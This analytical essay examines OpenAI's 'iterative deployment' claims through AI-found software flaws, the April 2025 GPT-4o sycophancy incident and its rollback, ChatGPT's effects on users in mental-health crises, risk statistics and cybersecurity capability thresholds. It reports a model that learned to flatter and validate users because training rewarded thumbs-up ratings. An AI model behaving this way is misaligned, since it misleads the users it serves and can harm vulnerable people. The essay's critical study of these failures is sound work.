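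In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the findings to the maintainers of open-source programs and keeps a public ledger of them. Maintainers have to deal with such reports no matter which company's model produced them, so the ledger is some evidence of whether society is coping, though it doesn't evaluate OpenAI's own releases.

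Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports Garrity's review of the ledger, which as of 2 November listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's total findings had grown by 11,813 over the previous eight weeks, and the fixes by 15. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost fifty years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

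That projection shouldn't be taken seriously, because the ledger is a poor measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Garrity had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find flaws in their own products and patch them quietly, those fixes never appear in the ledger. There may be many such fixes, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that 629 open-source findings were confirmed as patched, well up from 217 but still only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws in the same count.

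Part of the delay comes from people having to check what the models find. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still open.

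Organisations that use the software then have to install the fixes. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says the median time they took rose from 32 days to 43. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. These figures suggest that the typical defender still patches first, but that the margin has shrunk from 88 days to 37. The comparison is rough because Verizon and VulnCheck studied different sets of flaws, and Verizon collected its data before most of 2026's flood. The medians also don't show the worst cases. In the first half of 2026, attackers had already exploited 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

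Some institutions have clearly adapted. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws based on risk, with three days for the most dangerous. In October curl began accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. These adaptations have drawbacks. For example, anyone who wants to attack curl can now read about its minor flaws before they are fixed.

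So the same year supports different verdicts, depending on what "adapted" means:

| Definition of "adapted" | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller share of recorded flaws is exploited | 1.9% in early 2025, 1.4% in early 2026 | Adapted |
| Attackers exploit no more flaws than before | 884 in 2025, 1,363 by mid-November 2026 | Not adapted |
| Maintainers keep up with AI-found flaws | 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported | Not adapted, on an incomplete ledger |
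| Defenders typically patch before attackers strike | 43 days against 80 | Adapted, by a shrinking margin |
| Institutions change their rules | CISA and curl both did | Adapted |

Each of these definitions is defensible, so someone who chooses one after seeing the figures can conclude either that society adapted or that it failed to. The definitions also don't measure harm. A single exploited flaw in a hospital system could do more damage than a hundred exploited flaws in hobby websites.

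Talos is more hopeful and expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If that is right, 2026 was a painful year of clearing a backlog, and "adaptation in progress" would be a fair description of it. Talos's forecast would also be a good test if it included a date, because it would count against the forecast if the catalogue were still growing at this rate after that date.

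### Is inertia good news?

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4 came out in 2023, especially of the software business, but the economy was changing slowly. "I was wrong about a few things," he said, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He said "the economy just has so much inertia" because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he was grateful for this because it would make the transition "smoother and slower". Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) quotes him calling built-in inertia "probably a good feature of human society".

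Slow adoption is reassuring if the danger is that AI changes people's lives too fast. A firm that takes ten years to reorganise around AI gives its workers ten years to retrain. But people who are failing to adapt also "keep doing the same things". A hospital that is slow to buy an AI system may be equally slow to replace old software that AI has made easier to attack.

Which reading of Altman's remark is right depends on the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* separates two arguments that people often conflate, one about jobs and one about resilience to misuse. AI affects jobs slowly because companies first have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation. This inertia delays both the harm and the response, so Altman's remark is some comfort about employment. It is close to bad news about security,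 because a criminal with an AI model doesn't have to wait for the economy to reorganise, so inertia holds back mainly the defenders.

Altman's prediction about the speed of change failed. He openly admitted the mistake and took the result as good news. Rapid change could equally have passed as evidence that society was learning to live with AI, so neither outcome would have counted against the claim that society adapts.

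### Two attempts at a precise definition

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected negative impacts of an AI capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely it has spread. They sort the measures society can take into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. In software security, that might mean deterring attackers, patching flaws and restoring systems from backups. Write H(d, a) for the expected harm when a capability has spread to degree d and society has taken measures a. Society adapts when it moves to new measures a′ such that:

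H(d, a′) < H(d, a)

Both sides use the same degree of spread, d, which separates adaptation from the overall outcome. Suppose a capability causes 100 units of harm a year. It then spreads until harm would reach 300 if nobody did anything, but better defences keep it to 180. By this definition society has adapted well, even though annual harm has risen by 80%. The rise in exploited flaws in 2026 is therefore compatible with successful adaptation.

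The definition is useful for deciding which defences to fund, because it isolates what each one contributes, but it is less useful for testing OpenAI's doctrine. Nobody observes the 300 units of harm that would have occurred without the defences, so someone defending the doctrine can always say that things would have been worse. Judging whether a release was safe also requires a limit on how much actual harm is acceptable.

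The second idea, the "adaptation buffer", sets a deadline for adapting. The buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when only a few developers and their chosen users have it and everyone else can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than relying on keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands.

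Lawfare applies the idea to software and concludes that restricting access to a new model can give defenders valuable time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, though other people wait longer for the benefits. This buffer is temporary. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so that more actors find it worth acquiring. OpenAI likewise writes in its 2026 cyber plan that advanced hacking ability will "almost certainly" become available worldwide.

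### A version of the claim that could fail

The adaptation buffer can be set against the adaptation lag, the time from a capability becoming available, even to a few users, until a named institution or defence copes with it at a stated level. For a named harm, the claim that society adapts then becomes:

adaptation lag < adaptation buffer

If both periods start on the day the capability first appears, this means that the institution must be coping before the capability is widely available. It may fail at times before then while it is still adapting, but if it still can't cope by that date, it has failed to adapt. Comparing the two periods can also give reason to worry before anything has gone wrong, for example if hospitals needed eighteen months to cope with the last big advance in AI hacking and the next one looks likely to spread within nine.

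"Widely available" needs a definition too. It could mean the day when a model that anyone can download matches the original on a named test. Without a definition, a developer could say the buffer was still open after attackers already had the capability.

An ordinary public launch poses a harder problem because it may leave no buffer. If a capability first appears in a product that millions of people can use that day, every institution automatically fails the test. OpenAI could fairly reply that its weaker, earlier models served as the warning, and that the buffer should start with them. This is the strongest part of its case for releasing in steps, because people who have seen a weaker version of a danger can start preparing for a stronger one. But OpenAI would have to say at the time which danger a model was a warning of. After the event, someone can nearly always find an earlier model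 that hinted at the problem and count the buffer from its release so that society passes the test.

OpenAI also creates buffers deliberately. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders more capable and less restricted models than the public gets. In its plan, OpenAI argues against limiting such models to a very small number of partners because attackers won't wait. That may well be right, but any safety gained while the public lacks access comes partly from withholding the models, so OpenAI can't credit all of it to release.

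The plan comes closer to a testable claim than anything Altman has written about society in general, because it compares the speeds of two groups. It calls for OpenAI to equip trusted defenders "faster than adversaries can adapt". It also refers to "a limited window of time", which is another name for an adaptation buffer. But OpenAI doesn't specify how long the window is or how well equipped the defenders must be when it closes. The same page warns that "AI will reshape cybersecurity whether institutions are ready or not". If so, a hospital that isn't ready won't delay the next model, and OpenAI has set no date after which it would have to call that hospital's unreadiness a failure.

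## How quickly must failures be found and fixed for a feedback loop to be tight?

OpenAI has much more control over how fast it corrects failures than over how fast society adapts. Its claim to correct them quickly, through a "tight feedback loop", should be one of the easier ones to check, because OpenAI knows when it released each model, when complaints came in and when it changed something. But it would still need to specify whether "tight" means days or months, and whether the time is counted from the release or from the first complaint.

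### Five steps and two lags

A feedback loop for failures has five steps:

1. The model fails in use for the first time.
2. OpenAI discovers that something is wrong.
3. Its engineers trace the problem to a cause in the model or the product around it.
4. OpenAI makes a correction.
5. Tests or later experience show that the correction works.

The dates of these steps are t₁ to t₅. The *detection lag* is t₂ − t₁, the time from a failure's first occurrence to its discovery. The *correction lag* is t₅ − t₂, the time from its discovery to a fix shown to work. It ends at step 5 because a change that doesn't solve the problem isn't a fix. A developer can make its loop look faster than it is by measuring from the first official report instead of the first failure, or by measuring only until it announces a fix.

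How short the whole loop has to be depends on what goes wrong. Four days might be tight for a chatbot that flatters people and far too slow for an agent that deletes their files. Suppose a failure does harm at a rate r per day, and L is the most harm we would accept. The loop then has to close within L/r days. If the lesson is also meant to protect users of the next release, the loop has to close before that release, which is R days away:

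t₅ − t₁ < L/r and t₅ − t₁ < R

OpenAI has never set a value for L, but R is easy to estimate. In May 2025 it wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, since launching it a year earlier. That is about one every ten weeks. At that pace, if the loop takes six months, OpenAI will release two or three more updates before it can apply what it learned from the first.

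### April 2025, measured in days

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, gives the dates. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model. That took about 24 hours, so users had the faulty update for four or five days.

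OpenAI explained the mistake almost as quickly. Its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI added that the update's training had rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, but few companies explain a mistake in such detail within a week.

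The two days OpenAI took to notice the problem are less impressive given the warnings it had before launch. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, three of whom described a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up to discuss the sycophancy. But the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI launched the update and later called that "the wrong call".

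OpenAI detected the fault about two days after the rollout if detection means convincing the people in charge, but at or even before the rollout if it only means that somebody at the company noticed. The earlier date fits poorly with the doctrine's first claim, that real use brings out failures OpenAI's own tests would have missed. OpenAI's tests did miss this failure, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. An outside researcher had described the danger in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

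OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good. If that rule had been in force in April, it might well have stopped the update.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery within days, but it was only a partial correction. OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". That version dated from late March, and Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March update, so OpenAI had returned users to a model that its own chief executive had complained about. OpenAI kept that version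 because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it. On 8 May, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as sjadler, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025).

### The same year, measured in months

OpenAI had signs of a problem beyond flattery in March 2025, a month before the faulty update, when Altman and other leaders received many strange emails. The writers said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were at that time searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking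 with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

OpenAI made the corrections in stages. In August it made GPT-5, which was less validating, ChatGPT's default model. On 26 August, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that the company's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. It also reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in early October, and on 27 October it published detailed figures on how the new version handled such conversations.

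The length of the loop therefore depends on where we start and stop the clock:

| Clock starts | Rollback complete, 29 April | Detailed figures published, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI concludes that the update is faulty, 27 April | 2 days | 6 months |
| Rollout of the update complete, 25 April | 4 days | 6 months |
| Strange emails reach Altman, March | 1 to 2 months | 7 to 8 months |

A defender of OpenAI could object that the table mixes up a bad update, which OpenAI removed in days, with ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable people, a much harder problem with several causes. The objection is fair, but it helps OpenAI only a little. The two problems overlap, since OpenAI itself wrote in May that the update had validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger in ways that could affect mental health. If they really are separate, the four-day rollback doesn't show how quickly OpenAI can correct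 the more serious one. A developer that wants credit for fixing a failure quickly has to describe the failure before measuring how long the fix took.

The loop could also be measured from 2020, when an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions and some users came to depend on them. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A five-year loop seems an unfair measure, because the model and the product were so different, but Krueger's tests do mean that OpenAI had some idea of what to look for. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, described the behaviour reported in the March emails as something "we hadn't seen before".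 Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said similarly in November 2025 that new behaviours emerge every week as OpenAI adds features (Fortune, 2025). If that's right, some delay in detection is unavoidable, which makes it more important to look for known dangers.

### Did the October correction work?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the October version of GPT-5 with earlier models in three ways. It estimates how much less often the October version gave unsatisfactory responses in real use than the mid-August version. It reports how clinicians rated the new model's answers against GPT-4o's. It also reports how often each version behaved as OpenAI wanted on an automated test made up of difficult conversations.

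| Type of conversation | Fewer bad responses in real use, compared with August | Fewer bad responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These are large improvements. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although they thought it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in its own tests of long conversations.

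The figures also make the August correction look worse than it did at the time. In August, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement. By October, the August version was the baseline for comparison, and it had behaved as intended in only 27% of the hardest mental health conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail them, so ordinary users would have seen a much lower failure rate. Still, judging by a test that OpenAI built later, August was too early to count the problem as fixed.

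We also can't join the figures into one continuous record. If the real-use and clinician columns measured the same thing, and GPT-4o gave 100 bad responses in mental health emergencies, the October model would have given 61 and the August model 61/0.35, or about 174. August's GPT-5 would then have been far worse than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had said it was over 25% better. The most likely explanation is that the measures cover different conversations and different kinds of fault, so nobody outside the company can work out how much ChatGPT improved between April and October. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable.

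### Adler's demand for evidence

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published those figures, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, replied in the New York Times on 28 October. In the condensed reprint, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he asked OpenAI to prove that it had dealt with the harms instead of asking people to take its word for it. He wanted the company to report publicly on mental health risks at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and to compare the results with the past. He also wrote that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the April launch with less than ten dollars' worth of computing power.

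Adler called the previous day's figures a small step and criticised them for leaving out historical comparisons. The criticism is only partly right, because OpenAI did compare the new model's responses with those of older models, but it didn't compare how many users were in distress over time. For example, it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania but gave no earlier figure. Such a comparison would have been useful but hard to interpret, since the share could rise simply because more people in distress had started using ChatGPT. A record of how often the model made things worse, measured the same way each time, would be better evidence that OpenAI's corrections work.

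OpenAI warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones", and Georgetown Law (2025) criticised it for giving little detail on its methods and making no commitment to regular updates. In December 2025, a group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Storyboard18 reported that they proposed, among other things, that companies publish "detection and response timelines for sycophantic and delusional outputs". Those timelines would be close to the detection and correction lags defined above.

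OpenAI has published a good deal since then, though not quite what Adler asked for. It probably came closest to meeting his demand the day before his article appeared, when it committed to including emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, described new tests that simulate long conversations but gave no results. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes in May.

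On 30 October 2026, a year and two days after Adler's article, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report that it will publish every six months. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Its main subject is violence prevention (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, but it gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't list the measures that the report will contain, and promised only "meaningful findings" and "relevant data" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The report is also meant to cover "other community safety issues" and how well safeguards work, so it could include the mental health record Adler wanted. The fixed schedule is still an improvement, because people will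 notice if OpenAI misses an edition.

Outside testers have found that one of the safeguards does not work reliably. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a child seems to be planning self-harm. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported the results of more than 4,000 prompts, tested before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. These accounts had little history, and a real teenager's account might have given OpenAI's systems more information. But the institute is hard to dismiss as hostile to OpenAI, because it belongs to Common Sense Media, which had helped produce the favourable comparison of GPT-5 a year earlier.

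### Failures that nobody complains about

A feedback loop can look tight because the developer counts only the failures that are easy to see. OpenAI's most vocal users hated the April update and posted obviously absurd examples, such as the chatbot's verdict that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The people who wrote to Altman in March, however, were delighted. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of his own genius will give it a thumbs-up, so the ratings OpenAI used to learn what users wanted were useless for finding this fault, and they had helped cause the one in April.

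A developer's average detection time can mislead because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose ten faults appear on the same day. Users report six of them after two days, and nobody has noticed the other four after 300 days. The developer can truthfully say that it detects faults in two days on average, but if we include the other four at 300 days each, the average is at least 121 days. The published average would also get worse if the developer started searching for quiet failures, because it would find old ones. OpenAI's figures for 2025 look bad partly because it did start searching, and it would be a pity if they discouraged it from continuing.

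Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most serious failures of AI systems in use tend to be quiet. They look like normal operation, arise from several components together, build up over time, and weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. The paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common such failures are. But ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users fits the description rather well, especially the point about noticing and correcting mistakes, because a person who relies on a chatbot to check his beliefs has lost a way of finding out that the chatbot is wrong.

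Other industries deal with quiet failures by collecting reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but happened not to. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way of warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and air traffic controllers report such events in confidence. NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them.

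OpenAI had near misses of its own in early 2025. Some users believed extraordinary things for a few hours and then stopped, and the testers who disliked the April update reported a danger before it had hurt anyone. Both kinds of report were available before the rollback, but OpenAI had no routine for treating them as a reason to stop. Its October estimates are a step towards one, since they count conversations with warning signs rather than deaths or lawsuits. A near-miss system would also record what the model did in those conversations and how close it came to making things worse. Ideally, someone other than OpenAI would collect the reports.

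### Fixes that leave the cause in place

The other way to mistake a slow loop for a tight one is to count a patch as a correction. OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt gave the model new instructions but didn't change what it had learned in training. The rollback removed one badly trained version. Neither addressed the commercial reason for choosing that version, which was that people who tried it came back more often. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The commercial pressure that had favoured sycophancy was back, although this doesn't show that sycophancy itself had returned.

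The cause of a failure can also return through the training data. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers train each model on the best outputs of earlier ones. They gave a small language model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, kept only the correct solutions, trained the next version on them, and repeated this five times. The final version solved more than twice as many puzzles as the original. They proved that this procedure is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning in which the choice of which solutions to keep acts as the reward.

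In the experiment, a computer program kept only the correct answers. When real users decide which answers to save and share, they may prefer flattering ones, and a model trained on those answers would learn to flatter even if no engineer had asked it to. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* didn't test that, but it suggests that OpenAI could stop using thumbs-up ratings and still end up with a more sycophantic model a year later. In that case, more rounds of deployment would make the sycophancy worse.

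Long conversations show how hard it is to tell a lasting correction from a temporary one. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in August 2025, reported over 95% reliability in October, announced new tests for it in February 2026, and released more updates in May for risks that emerge over time. Perhaps each step built on the last, or perhaps the October fix failed in situations that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered. The simplest way to find out would be to run the October 2025 test, unchanged, on every later model and publish the scores. But OpenAI cautioned in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that describes its safety tests, that the new tests might change over time.

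## When is a mistake low-stakes?

A slow correction matters less if the failure does little harm in the meantime. The doctrine's second claim is that failures appear while AI systems are still too weak to do much damage. OpenAI used the phrase "while the stakes are relatively low" in 2023, and a month later Altman applied the same idea to the company's own mistakes. The word "relatively" implies a comparison, but OpenAI has never said what it is comparing today's stakes with.

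### A comparison with no fixed point

The most natural reading is that today's stakes are low compared with those of superintelligence. In the same 2023 text, OpenAI wrote of a "boundless downside and boundless upside" and said it would operate as if the risks were existential, meaning that they threaten humanity's survival. Any harm that an AI system can do today is small compared with a boundless downside. Both a bad medical answer and a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would count as low-stakes. On this reading, nothing that happens before superintelligence arrives could show that the stakes were no longer relatively low.

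Whether the stakes count as low also depends on what they are compared with. They rise with nearly every release relative to the previous model, because each model is more capable and more people rely on it. Relative to the benefits, a mistake that kills ten people might count as small if the same system saved a thousand. Two people may therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the stakes are already high. To settle the matter, they would need a fixed threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

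### Four readings of "low stakes"

They would also have to agree on what to measure. One choice is between the harm a failure actually did and the harm that was to be expected from it, given what could have happened. Another is between counting harm one incident at a time and adding it all up. Together these choices give four readings:

| | Per incident | In total |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual harm** | The damage this failure did | The damage all such failures have done so far |
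| **Expected harm** | The average damage to expect from one such failure | That average, multiplied by how often such failures will happen |

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage each time it attempts a task, and otherwise does none. The expected damage is $10 million per attempt, but a developer that looks only at past outcomes could let the agent attempt the task a hundred times and would probably see no damage.

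In ordinary English, a stake is what someone could lose, so a gambler who bets his house and wins has still played for high stakes. Calling a mistake low-stakes should therefore mean that its expected harm was low, and expected harm is also what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody can observe expected harm directly, and people who defend a past release tend to point to the actual harm instead, because it is on record and usually smaller.

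### Small rates, large numbers

The difference between harm per incident and harm in total is especially large for a product as popular as ChatGPT. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Altman had put the number of weekly users at about 800 million earlier that month. So:

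0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The 0.07% of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania come to another 560,000, although the two groups probably overlap.

These people were in danger, but ChatGPT did not harm all of them. Many would have been suicidal without it, and some may have received a reply that helped. But with so many people in danger, the replies have to be very good. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, it would harm 12,000 people a week. To keep that number below 100, it would have to harm fewer than one in 12,000.

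OpenAI often describes such rates as low. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of ChatGPT's replies with the new model, and said "the absolute rate remains low". It also forecast that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even a rate of 0.02% means 200,000 disallowed replies per billion. Most may be minor, and the automated grader that counts them makes mistakes, but a rate alone can't show that the total harm is small.

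Total harm also depends on how many people use the product. If OpenAI halves the rate of bad replies while the number of replies doubles, the number of bad replies stays the same. The stakes can therefore rise as use grows, even if the model gains no new capability.

A defender could fairly reply that the benefits also grow with the number of users, and that any service with 800 million users will play some part in terrible events. That is a good reason not to condemn a release on its total harm alone. But it doesn't show that a mistake is low-stakes, because a mistake can do a lot of harm even when the benefits outweigh it.

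### How little a clean record proves

For catastrophes, the record looks much better, because no OpenAI release has caused one. How much should that reassure us?

Suppose every release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability of *n* releases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual way to find the highest plausible *p* is to ask how large it could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5% of the time:

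(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works well when *n* is large, and the exact formula gives these upper bounds:

| Releases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If OpenAI has made twenty major releases without a catastrophe, the record alone can't rule out a risk of up to about 14% per release. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten releases would be 78%. To lower the upper limit on the risk to 1% per release, OpenAI would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe. At one release every ten weeks, the pace at which it updated GPT-4o, that would take almost 58 years.

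The risk could be far lower than 14%. Twenty clean releases do rule out a risk of 50% per release, since the chance of such a record would then be about one in a million. Anyone who believes the risk is tiny needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the models couldn't cause a catastrophe if they tried.

OpenAI did have such tests, which is one reason its releases are not equal trials. In April 2025, it wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, the releases up to that point were safe because the models were weak, and they tell us almost nothing about whether OpenAI's safeguards would hold with a model strong enough to be dangerous.

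The releases aren't independent either. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, so a flaw in one safeguard could be present in ten models. If nobody has found that flaw yet, the ten clean releases are closer to one trial than to ten. Some harms also take time to appear, and a model released last month has had little time to cause them.

Not all of these complications count against OpenAI. If the company learns from each release, its safeguards improve and later releases may be safer than earlier ones. But the idea that releases lead to this improvement is part of the doctrine, so a defender can't assume it when using the clean record as evidence for the doctrine.

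### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI comes closest to a fixed standard in the same framework, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework covers three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it, though the details differ.

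A model reaches High if it significantly increases a risk of severe harm that already exists, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, it can do so in either of two ways:

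- It finds previously unknown flaws and builds working attacks "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

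These thresholds are much more precise than "relatively low". They concern what a model could do, so they are closer to expected harm than to actual harm, and a model can cross one without hurting anybody. But expected harm also depends on the probability that someone misuses the model or that it acts dangerously by itself, and OpenAI doesn't say how low that probability must be for a risk to count as sufficiently minimised.

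OpenAI also limits the framework to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel them at once or cannot feasibly repair them. A feedback loop doesn't prevent such harms, because the damage is done before anyone can learn from it. OpenAI seems to accept this, writing that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. So even by OpenAI's account, learning from mistakes is a method for lesser harms. That division seems sensible, but it makes it important to know which harms count as lesser.

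We can't quite tell from the definition of severe harm which mistakes are low-stakes. A failure that killed 500 people would fall below the threshold, but hardly anyone would call it low-stakes, and OpenAI doesn't claim it would be. The company says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. But that threshold applies to one incident at a time, so thousands of small harms spread over millions of conversations might never reach it.

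### The first Critical model

In August 2026, after tests of an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

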